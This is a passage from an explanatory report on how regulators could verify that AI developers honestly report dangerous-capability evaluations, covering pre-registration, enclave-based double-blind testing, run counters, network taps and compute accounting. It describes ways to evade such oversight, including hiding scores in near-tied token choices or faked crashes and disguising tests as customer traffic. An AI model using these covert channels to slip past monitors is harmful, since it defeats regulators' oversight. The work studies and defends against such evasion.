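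The apparent fall from 42% to under 10% in six months is unusually large, and the two figures may not count the same trials. Bruckner notes that an independent dashboard gives a different rate from the EMA's, possibly because the dashboard lacks data on deadline extensions. Regulators also don't seem to check whether the uploaded documents contain everything the law requires.

*Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that researchers deliberately left finished trials marked "ongoing" to escape the deadline and avoid disclosing results. To prevent this, an AI registry would need a fixed end date for each run. It also couldn't copy the 21-day grace period, since many evaluations finish within hours.

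### PRML: fixing the pass mark first

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is a small open-source project that brings this idea to AI tests. Its maker describes it in a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors support projects. It works like this:

1. Before the run, the developer fills in a file with nine fields. They include the metric, the threshold, whether the score has to be above or below it, a hash of the test data and the random seed.
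2. The software rewrites the file in a standard layout, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and hashes it with SHA-256.
3. An independent authority signs the hash together with the current time.
4. If the developer wants, it can also add the hash to Rekor, a public log.
5. After the run, anyone can check the file and the reported score against the original hash. The software returns PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED.

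Suppose a developer registers a limit of 15% on a test of dangerous tasks, and the model completes 16% of them. The software returns FAIL. If the developer then changes the limit to 20%, the file no longer matches its original hash, and the software returns TAMPERED. The software detects the edit only if the person checking supplies the original hash. Otherwise it hashes the edited file and returns PASS, as PyPI's *PRML pre-registration integration for Giskard scenario results* warns.

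PRML's maker acknowledges that a valid check proves that the developer set the criterion first, but not that the result is correct. The maker also acknowledges that PRML has no standard way yet to link the file to the run it describes, so a developer could do ten runs and attach the file to the best one. Fixing this is the largest item in the maker's $30,000 plan.

At the end of August 2026, the project had no outside funding and no paying users. Its maker plans to stop developing it unless somebody seriously adopts it by February 2027. One assurance firm objected that its own assessment plans already set the criteria before testing. That may be enough for a client who trusts the firm, but a regulator can't check when a private plan was written.

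*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) shows one way to link an evaluation run to rules saved beforehand. The study tested whether a language model honestly reports the outcome of a text adventure game. Each run's log records which version of the study's files the run used, including the decision rules. For one series, Bronder saved the rules 18 seconds before the run started, and the log records that version. Bronder drafted another set of rules while the run was already under way, but before reading any results.

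Bronder argues that someone would have to fabricate hours of logs to make it look as if the rules were saved before the run. This is reasonable protection against a careless researcher, but an AI developer could avoid fabricating anything by doing a first run, saving the rules, and then repeating the run.

### How rare pre-registration is

*Evaluation Cards* includes a field for a link to a pre-registration, but the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the paper. Some AI tests may still have been pre-registered, since the database draws on published sources and leaves most decisions made before a run to separate systems.

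PRML's maker also read 29 case studies from a Singaporean testing programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. A reader could work out the decision rule in only three of the studies.

In early 2026, NIST sought comments on draft voluntary guidance, which it describes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to PRML's maker, the draft compares setting criteria in advance to pre-registration in science. The maker also points to PREP-Eval, a proposed protocol for AI evaluations that calls for a time-stamped registration.

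### Rehearsing in private

An AI developer can rehearse an evaluation in hours without involving outsiders. A drug company would struggle to rehearse a late-stage trial in secret, because the trial needs doctors, clinics and many participants (a median of about 440 in the newer antidepressant trials).

Registration has the same weakness as a public log, because a developer can first run an evaluation privately, then register and repeat it only if the private run had a lucky result. The registration's timestamp will genuinely predate the official run, and the result will be correct.

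A developer can also register an evaluation many times and report only one of the registrations. PRML's timestamps don't prevent this by themselves, because nobody else has to know how many the developer obtained. For example, the developer could register limits of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% in four separate files. If the model then completes 12% of the tasks, the developer shows the regulator only the file with the 15% limit and gets a valid PASS.

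The table shows how three countermeasures affect these tricks, along with two others that involve private runs.

| Countermeasure | Registering many times, reporting once | Repeating a lucky private run | Choosing a weak set-up in private | Hiding a dangerous result from a private run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered registrations | Exposes it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Mandatory reporting | Deters it, if enforced | No effect | No effect | No effect |
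| Test items released after registration | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect |

Numbered registrations expose gaps just as numbered signatures from graders do, but only if a single registry issues the numbers and the regulator accepts no others. The registry also has to treat related companies as one developer, because otherwise a subsidiary could register the doubtful runs.

Mandatory reporting needs a penalty that doesn't depend on a regulator's willingness to impose fines. One option is to count a registered run as a failure if its result isn't reported by the deadline. If a run crashes, the developer could be allowed to retry it under the same registration number after handing over the partial transcript. However, harsher penalties for failed registrations give developers more reason to do unregistered trial runs first.

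*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong et al., 2026) proposes another way to discourage repeated attempts, as part of a protocol for checking whether AI research agents have made real discoveries. Before the first attempt, the organisers set a total allowance for statistical error and divide it among a fixed number of audits. For example, if they divide a 5% allowance equally among five audits, each can have at most a 1% chance of wrongly passing. An audit uses up its share once it starts, even if nobody finishes it, so abandoning one that is going badly gains nothing.

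Ning and colleagues also want an independent authority to hold the test and secure the records before each run starts. So far they have tried the protocol only on their own machines, without such an authority.

Releasing the test items only after registration prevents a developer from rehearsing the evaluation and registering it after a lucky result. Luck and colleagues have the auditor draw questions after the developer commits to its model for the same reason. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme (MeriTalk, *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*) that tests models on data it withholds from developers. The programme is voluntary and starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One (2026), so it doesn't yet cover the most worrying capabilities.

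Fresh items don't help if the developer uses rehearsals to find a set-up that makes the model look weak. Small changes to the set-up can change the results a lot. When Bronder added one sentence telling the model what counted as success, the model's false verdicts fell from 18 in 59 games to none in 58.

Suppose a model completes 20% of dangerous tasks with a good prompt but only 8% with a poor one, and the limit is again 15% on 50 fresh tasks. The model passes about 19% of the time with the good prompt and about 96% of the time with the poor one, even if the developer doesn't pick favourable tasks or seeds. The regulator should therefore specify the prompts, tools and time limits itself, or let an independent tester look for the set-up in which the model completes the most tasks.

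None of these countermeasures reveals a dangerous result from a rehearsal, such as a successful break-in. US law on clinical trials leaves a comparable gap. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the law exempts phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people. A law could require AI developers to register rehearsals too, but a developer could ignore that requirement unless the regulator had some independent way to learn that a rehearsal took place.

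## Google DeepMind's evaluation inside secure hardware

Fresh test questions normally work only once, because the developer sees them when it runs the test. An enclave can keep the questions secret even during the test. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside organisations had tested one of its models this way. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers.

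The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest in its family. AVERI, the non-profit auditing institute behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, tested it on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with private questions of its own, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes the method. The paper is the participants' own account, since its authors come from Google, both testers, MLCommons and OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software.

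The evaluation mainly aimed to keep test questions out of training data. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a model that has seen the questions to a student who has seen the exam in advance. Testers usually rely on contracts and the developer's promise not to log their prompts. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods gave testers too little protection.

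### What an attestation proves

The maker of an enclave chip burns secret numbers into it at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.

An attestation is a signed measurement, which is a hash of the software that the enclave loaded. The software comes in layers, such as the firmware, the operating system and the evaluation program, and each layer hashes the next before starting it. A common way to combine the hashes is

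new measurement = H(old measurement, hash of the next layer)

so a change to any layer changes the final value, much as a change to one record changes a Merkle root.

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, a regulator who receives an attestation must check three things: that its signature traces back to the chip maker's certificate, that its measurement matches software the regulator trusts, and that it contains a random number the regulator has just sent. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old attestation.

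A matching measurement is useful only if somebody knows what the software does. Trask and colleagues' design therefore calls for reproducible builds, so that anyone can compile the published source code and get an identical file with the same hash. If the operator has substituted another program, one honest person can expose it by rebuilding the code and publishing the mismatch.

So far, this proves only that a genuine chip loaded certain software. To prove a test result, the software also has to hash the model and the test, and have the chip sign those hashes together with the score. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that does this. Its signature covers

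measurement, H(model), H(test code and questions), R

where R is the score. If the hardware is sound, this proves correctness, because it ties the score to a particular model and a particular test. It doesn't prove that the test was any good.

The measurement also describes the software only as it was when it loaded. Trask and colleagues give the example of an administrator who logs in remotely and changes the program after the chip has signed its hash, so enclave software has to disable remote login. They speculate that if a model tampered with its own test software, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. Their own example suggests that this would happen only if something kept measuring the software during the run.

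### The workflow

An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the cloud provider. The pilot also had to protect two users of the same enclave from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires can agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave is running it, and send in their balances.

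Trask and colleagues extend this to an AI evaluation in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The tester prepares its questions and evaluation code.
2. One side launches the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can first submit a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
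5. Each side uploads its real code and secret data. The enclave creates a new pair of keys when it starts, and the attestation includes the public one. Each side can therefore set up an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave it has just checked, and it sends nothing unless the measurement matches.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, with any secret parts blacked out, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code once both sides have approved it, then releases the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

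The secret data enters the enclave before both sides give final approval, so they rely on OpenMined's program, PySyft, to run nothing until both have agreed. PySyft is open source and is part of the attested software.

The blacked-out code in step 6 is the hard part, because the millionaires can read their whole program but an AI company's code contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues respond that any such code consists of elementary operations that aren't secret, such as adding two grids of numbers. A checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The tester then knows the hidden code can't leak the questions, even without knowing what it does.

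### Where the pilot fell short

The pilot didn't fully follow this design. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source operations would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. Google's model server did communicate through local sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, but AVERI knowingly accepted that it had to trust the code it couldn't inspect. The announcement's claim that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore a bit stronger than the technical report supports.

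The attestation also had two problems. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't reproduce the exact file because the build uses private signing keys. And Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google.

This second problem seems more serious than they make it sound. They explain that an enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. That's reassuring when the cloud provider is a neutral third party, but here the cloud provider was Google, whose model was being tested. AVERI was relying on Google's service to confirm that Google's machine was running the right software. An independent verification service would help. So would using another company's cloud, though Google may not want to put its weights there.

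Trask and colleagues also don't describe any check that the weights Google uploaded were the ones its customers use. Schnabl and colleagues' system checks this by having the developer serve the model after the audit from an enclave that runs only if the weights' hash matches the audited one. Each customer gets a signature covering the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

### Scale and overhead

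The pilot ran on a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, inside a virtual machine protected by Intel's enclave technology. AVERI's questions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AILuminate has over 24,000 prompts per language, but Trask and colleagues say only that they used a selection.

The cited computing overhead of less than 5% comes from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, and not from the pilot. The overhead can be higher when testers study a model's internal activity. Tinfoil (2026), whose software containers run in enclaves, reports an overhead of 33% to 38% in a test by the think tank Pour Demain that gave auditors tools for doing this. Even that is far less than the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof, which can take about 70 times as much computation as running the model.

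Larger models are harder to evaluate this way. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 such GPUs just to hold its parameters. Trask and colleagues say the next step is to link many enclaves through encrypted connections. The team behind an earlier trial warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could then leak information about the model.

People's time was a bigger obstacle than computing in the pilot. Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

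### The 2024 trial

In the earlier trial, in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested the same approach with stand-ins for their real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2 took the place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset took the place of the institute's test. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

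The trial mostly tested the procedure, because no one would have lost anything if the enclave had failed. It was more independent than the 2026 pilot in one respect. Neither the developer nor the tester had to vouch for its own machine, because the enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and services from Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation.

### What Attestable Audits cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which have no GPU. They used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter to save memory, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table compares the enclave with three ordinary set-ups, and its accuracy column is for MMLU.

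| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores at the enclave's hourly price | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio is for the second row. The enclave itself costs $5.80 against the GPU's $0.12, or about 48 times as much. Evaluating 10⁸ tokens in the enclave would cost $5,800 and take one machine 1.7 years. With Solberg's system, proving the same number of tokens from a model four times as large would cost less, at $1,560.

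Most of this overhead has little to do with enclaves. On the same four cores, the model ran only 10% slower inside the enclave than outside it. The cost per token was about twice as high mainly because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a larger machine, part of which was outside the enclave. The rest of the overhead comes from using ordinary processors instead of GPUs. They expected a version on enclave-capable GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, and based on NVIDIA's figure, it could be much lower.

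Another weakness appears in the accuracy column, where the uncompressed model did clearly better than the first three rows. The differences among those three could easily be chance, with only 500 questions. Schnabl and colleagues let a developer audit the compressed model and serve the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. As with models converted for a zero-knowledge proof, a regulator should insist on testing the version that customers get.

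### Trust in an enclave and trust in a proof

A zero-knowledge proof requires much less trust in hardware than an attestation does. The table compares what a regulator has to assume before believing a score.

| Assumption about | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | It keeps its certification keys safe and certifies only genuine chips | None |
| Firmware | The closed-source lowest layers work as described | None |
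| Cloud operator | It doesn't collude with the chip maker | None |
| Physical access | Nobody successfully attacks the chip or its memory | None |
| Mathematics | Hashes, signatures and encryption are secure | The proof system's assumptions hold |
| Software | The attested program has no serious flaws | The circuit and the checking program have no serious flaws |

Targeted attacks through the firmware are less of a worry because, as Trask and colleagues point out, everyone who uses the same hardware gets the same firmware, so the operator can't give one tester a special version. The attestation also includes the firmware's security version, so a tester can reject old versions with known flaws.

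Researchers have broken enclave protections by tampering with the memory hardware, and Intel and AMD generally don't promise protection against attacks that require such physical access. This matters more for AI evaluations than for most uses of enclaves, because a developer with its own data centre has physical access to the hardware and a motive to falsify results. Someone who extracted a chip's signing key could sign a false attestation for any result.

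Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. If the regulator accepts a score only when all the enclaves agree, a cheater has to break every enclave to fake it. But each enclave also holds a copy of the weights and the questions, so an attacker can steal them by breaking just one.

Besides being faster than zero-knowledge proofs, enclaves have the big advantage of hiding the test questions from the developer. This makes them better for a secret test that somebody wants to reuse. A developer making a zero-knowledge proof has to see the questions because it runs the model on its own computers. A regulator could combine the two methods, for instance by asking for a proof when a particular result is in dispute, but the developer would then see the questions involved.

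### Who holds the results

AVERI received the answers from its test in encrypted form, decrypted them, and had its own staff grade them. It then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale numbers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI took no payment for the work. The public learned that the method works, but nobody has published a safety score for Gemini from either test.

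MLCommons may also have limited what could be published. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing results from any part of AILuminate, except official results that MLCommons has published itself. It isn't clear whether this rule applied to the pilot.

For a regulator, this could change at step 7 of the workflow. The two sides choose who receives the results before the enclave runs anything, so a law could require them to include the regulator. The developer then couldn't withhold a bad result after seeing it. Giving the developer too much detail is also risky, because repeated submissions can undermine even a private test.

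### Numbering the runs

An enclave could also help prove completeness if its software numbered the runs, as an outside grader could number its signatures. The software would add one to a counter before each run and put the new number in the run's start and end records, along with hashes of the model and the test. The chip would sign both records whatever the outcome, so failed and aborted runs would have numbers too.

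The enclave should send out the start record and the new count before the model answers anything. Otherwise, an operator who suspected that a run was going badly could cut the power and leave no trace of the run. The regulator also needs the latest count, signed together with a random number that the regulator chose, so that the developer can't supply an old count.

The main difficulty is preserving the counter when the enclave shuts down. The software can save the count to disk in encrypted form so that the operator can't read or change it, but the operator can still replace the disk's contents with an older copy. If the count was 41 yesterday and is 44 today, restoring yesterday's copy lets the developer do another "run 42" and hide the first one. Schnabl and colleagues consider this kind of rollback attack, but their published protocols leave out the details of preventing replays.

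One solution is a hardware counter that can only go up. However, a developer with 50 machines would have 50 counters and could show the regulator just one. It would be better for an outside body to issue signed numbers, and for the enclave software to refuse to start a run until it receives one. The outside body would then have a list of every run started on any of the machines, without seeing the model or the questions. The regulator would have to reject results from any enclave whose measurement showed different software.

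Trask and colleagues describe neither a run counter nor signed results in the pilot, because they aimed for secrecy, not completeness. AVERI knows about its own test and could tell a regulator if Google left it out of the disclosed records. The 2024 trial came a little closer to proving completeness, because both sides could see a shared log of every action recorded in the project.

*Attestable Audits* comes closest. In its protocol, the enclave publishes one attestation when it starts, before anybody loads a model, and another with the final score, so an abandoned audit would leave a start without a result. But the first attestation doesn't identify the model, and an operator who controls the network could block either message. Schnabl and colleagues exclude such blocking from the attacks they defend against.

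Even a perfect counter would cover only the runs inside enclaves that use it. Google keeps its own copy of the weights, so it could test Gemini a thousand times on ordinary servers without the counter recording those tests.

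## Recording everything that leaves a data centre

To learn about tests on ordinary servers, a regulator needs a record that the developer can't switch off. One place to make it is the data centre's network connection, because the people who read test results usually work elsewhere and the results have to reach them through a cable.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that taps every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic in both directions and sends the hashes to the regulator, while the developer keeps the traffic. The regulator can later pick any hash, and the developer must send the matching data to a secure checking facility. The facility confirms that the data gives the same hash, then reruns the computation that supposedly produced the data. The regulator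 learns whether the check passed but doesn't see the data.

### From a hash back to a computation

Suppose the device makes one hash for every 150 network packets, and each packet carries one token. Two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens, sent one after the other. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the regulator challenges that hash, the developer sends both prompts, both answers and a note of which tokens the hash covers. The facility reruns the model, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If any token differs, the new hash won't match the device's.

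Larger groups save storage but require more computation for each challenge. With one hash a month, the facility would have to rerun a month of work to check that hash.

If the groups are very small, the regulator can read the conversations. For example, when each hash covers one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the regulator can hash every possible token and find the match. The usual remedy is to add a secret random number to each commitment, but a developer that can send out random-looking numbers can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues instead suggest at least ten tokens per packet, or 100 packets per hash.

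### Why neither side has to trust the other's processor

The regulator worries that the developer will smuggle data past the device, and the developer worries that the device will leak its secrets to the regulator. A processor that both sides trust would solve this, but proving that a chip has no hidden flaws is very hard. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, each side relies on its own parts and watches the other's through optical splitters. A splitter, which sends part of the light in a fibre down a second path, has no software to hack.

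The regulator's processor computes the hashes. A splitter on its output gives the developer a copy, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is going out. The processor could still send signals by releasing some hashes slightly early or late, so a second device, owned by the developer, sends them on at regular intervals. Another splitter lets the regulator check that this second device hasn't changed the hashes.

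The developer's outgoing packets need similar treatment. Each packet's header contains some numbers that the sender can choose freely, such as the port number of a connection. Someone who uses port 5000 for a 0 and port 5001 for a 1 can send one hidden bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The device therefore replaces these numbers with random ones and holds packets briefly so that their timing can't carry a message.

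Whoever chose the random numbers could hide messages in them, so the developer and the regulator choose them together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, so neither can steer the result. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them by writing a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100.

### Storage, cost and feasibility

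Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for 100,000 NVIDIA Hopper GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. They assume the worst case, in which every token gets its own hash and travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting. That makes 6.3 × 10¹⁵ hashes a year. Each year, the regulator would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes, and the developer 1,260 petabytes of traffic.

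The developer's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. At the same price per terabyte, the regulator's drives would cost about €3.6 million. Making one hash per 100 packets would cut the regulator's storage to two petabytes.

Hashing the outgoing traffic looks easy. A programmable chip costing around $4,000 could hash all of it, about 40 gigabytes a second, with roughly 13% of its capacity. Stock exchanges already use similar taps to timestamp trades. However, the complete device exists only as a design, and a Python simulation handled 39 megabits a second, about 8,000 times too slow. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

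The design also depends on somebody monitoring the building to make sure that the tapped links are the only way out, since a developer could otherwise send data by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya and colleagues leave this monitoring out of scope, along with how to rerun computations, whether declared work is legal, and how to find undeclared data centres.

### An unlogged evaluation behind the taps

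Cankaya and colleagues designed the system for data centres that answer customers' requests. They don't discuss evaluations, so applying the system to evaluations is an inference. In the earlier example, a ninth run scored 95 and never entered the developer's log. If that run took place behind the taps and an engineer read the score in an office, the score crossed the taps and the regulator holds a hash that covers it. The developer can't explain that hash without revealing the run. It could claim to have lost the data, so the regulator should treat missing data as a violation.

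The regulator first has to challenge the right hash, though. By the spot-check formula, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that misreports 0.1% of its records. If it misreports only one record in a million, the same confidence takes about 3.2 million challenges. (In a log of exactly a million records, it would be quicker to check them all.)

An evaluation could leave an even smaller trace. The 10⁸ tokens in the running example would take up about six in every million packets the cluster sends in a day, even if the developer exported the whole transcript at one token per packet. Finding it would take around 550,000 challenges. If the developer exports only the score, it can fit in one of the day's 17 trillion packets, and random challenges would have almost no chance of finding it.

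The developer could also disguise the test as customer traffic by sending the questions through an ordinary customer account and recording the answers outside. Every hash would match and every rerun would succeed, because the model did give those answers. To catch this, the facility would have to search the stored conversations for test questions. It could probably search all of them, since searching text takes far less computation than rerunning a model. But the search could miss newly written questions, and it could flag real customers who ask about breaking into networks.

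A developer could also hide the score inside innocent traffic. The facility has to tolerate small deviations in a rerun because of GPU rounding, so the developer can encode the score in its choices between nearly tied tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this can hide about 0.1 bits per token. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 needs seven bits, so it would fit in about 70 tokens of a chatbot's answer.

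The developer could even pretend that a server crashed partway through an answer. The stopping point in an answer of up to 8,000 tokens can carry 13 bits, more than enough for a score. A cluster with 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 real hardware failures a day, so one more wouldn't attract attention.

Cankaya and colleagues say that trying to block every hidden bit is probably futile. They mostly want to stop large exports, such as a stolen model, but even these could get through in the worst case. If the developer controlled every answer from 200,000 GPUs, it could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making reruns exactly repeatable would nearly close this channel, but the developer could still leak data by faking crashes.

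Some test results might never need to leave the data centre. If an AI agent inside the cluster runs the tests, reads the scores and picks the best variant, the taps may record only the finished model leaving.

### Adding up the computation

In compute accounting, the regulator checks for the work itself rather than its results. The developer declares everything its chips did, and the regulator compares the total with what the chips could have done. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the regulator would rerun part of the declared work to check that the declarations are true. The developer would then show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

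*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do the comparison. The regulator can count the hours the chips were busy and compare them with the time the declared work should take if done efficiently. It can estimate the number of operations from measurements such as power use. Or it can check whether the chips' physical signals, such as changes in power over time, fit the declared work.

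All three leave a margin of error. Suppose the regulator assumes that the declared work uses 40% of the chips' theoretical speed, but the developer has found a way to reach 44%. The work then finishes in 91% of the expected time, which leaves 9% of that time free for other work.

An evaluation needs far less than that. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. With 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters, a run of 10⁸ tokens takes

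2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish the whole evaluation in one second. These figures are assumptions, but the throughput that Cankaya and colleagues assume gives a similar time, half a second. In practice, the developer might run the evaluation on 100 chips for 17 minutes.

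A day has 86,400 seconds, so an accounting error of 1% could hide 864 such runs. To notice a single run, the regulator would have to account for the day's work to within about 0.001%.

Even 1% looks optimistic if the regulator relies on power meters. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much work an NVIDIA A100 GPU could do without a power meter detecting it. A chip's energy use per operation depends on the numbers it multiplies, and some numbers, such as zeros, take less energy. A cheater can therefore do the declared work on such numbers and use the saved energy for other work. In a test, this hid extra work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without raising total energy use.

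Kimpson and colleagues calculated that up to 116% could go unmetered in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. The limit falls to 5.9% under several favourable assumptions, including that the regulator knows the chip's clock speed, which no method ready for use can establish. They haven't extended the calculation to a whole data centre, but a 5.9% margin on the example cluster would be enough for about 5,000 evaluations a day.

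### Sensors built to find training

Other sensors do much better at a different task, detecting unfamiliar workloads. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to one GPU and recorded the GPU's current while it was idle or answering prompts. Software then flagged any pattern unlike those recordings. It caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

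The software would probably miss evaluations because they consist of answering prompts, which it treats as normal. The probe can distinguish an idle chip from a busy one, so it might expose an evaluation on a chip the developer had declared idle. The developer could avoid this by running the evaluation on chips already serving customers.

Meters further from the chips have the same limitation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, when many GPUs train a model together. On simulated data, their method found at least 96% of training runs that the operator didn't try to hide. Answering prompts doesn't produce this rhythm. Scher and Thiergart also like the idea of restricting the connections between groups of chips so that they can answer prompts but can't efficiently train a large model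 together, which wouldn't affect evaluations.

This research mostly concerns activities much larger than an evaluation. Baker and colleagues set out to verify work that takes thousands of chips several months. Even running 1,000 chips for two months uses 1.4 million chip-hours, while the example evaluation uses 28. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale use of a model could go undetected because it falls within the sensors' margin of error.

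They think taps on the links between servers inside the cluster might do better with small-scale use. But each tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to keep only a sample or process the data as it arrived. Nobody yet knows how to prove from such recordings that a cluster ran only the declared code.

### Undeclared clusters

None of these sensors help if the evaluation takes place somewhere the regulator doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because a few companies make most of the chips and a developer can spread its work over many sites. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that they stay there. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that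 report their own location, which would need strong protection against tampering.

Tracking chips could expose a large hidden cluster, but an evaluation doesn't need one. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips in two ordinary servers could finish the example evaluation in under two hours, if the model fits in their memory. Baker and colleagues suggest that users with few chips could be exempt from tracking, which might cover those two servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat, but two servers in an office would hardly show up.

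The developer would still have to get the model's weights to those servers. If it trained the model behind taps, the regulator would have hashes of the weights leaving. Developers routinely copy models to other data centres to serve customers, so the transfer wouldn't be suspicious in itself. The regulator could require the developer to declare every destination, and then ask what each copy was for.

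### What each method could detect

The table applies these methods to unlogged evaluations, which is again an inference from designs made for other purposes.

| Method | Could detect | Would probably miss | What the developer must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random challenges to hashed traffic | Large exports of unlogged transcripts | A score sent on its own, or a test disguised as customer traffic | Taps on every link, a monitored building, and stored traffic |
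| Searching all the stored traffic | Known test questions, even from a fake customer | New questions, or tests that stay inside the cluster | Software that reads every customer's conversations |
| Compute accounting | Hundreds or thousands of runs a day on a large cluster | A single run | Declaring all work, meters, and reruns of a sample |
| Current probes on chips | A run on a chip declared idle | A run on a chip that is serving customers | A probe on each chip |
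| Tracking chips | A large undeclared cluster | A few servers | Inspections and cameras |

Recording would also intrude on customers, because the developer would have to keep their conversations for as long as the regulator might challenge a hash, even if the customers had asked it to delete them.

The stored hashes, like a committed log, become much more useful if an employee hands over a transcript of the ninth run. Without the developer's help, the regulator could split the transcript into the same packets, hash them and search its own records for a match. A match would show that this exact transcript left the data centre, and when. This works only if each hash covers packets from a single file, since nobody could rebuild a mixed group from the transcript alone.

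## Legal duties and inspection from within

None of the methods described so far can reliably find a single unlogged run. A government can instead order the developer to disclose its runs, punish it for leaving any out, and send inspectors into the company to check. The model stays secret from the public and competitors, but a few outsiders see confidential records.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, try to make them misbehave, document the tests and report serious incidents. They must give their documentation, including evaluation results, to the European Commission's AI Office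 on request.

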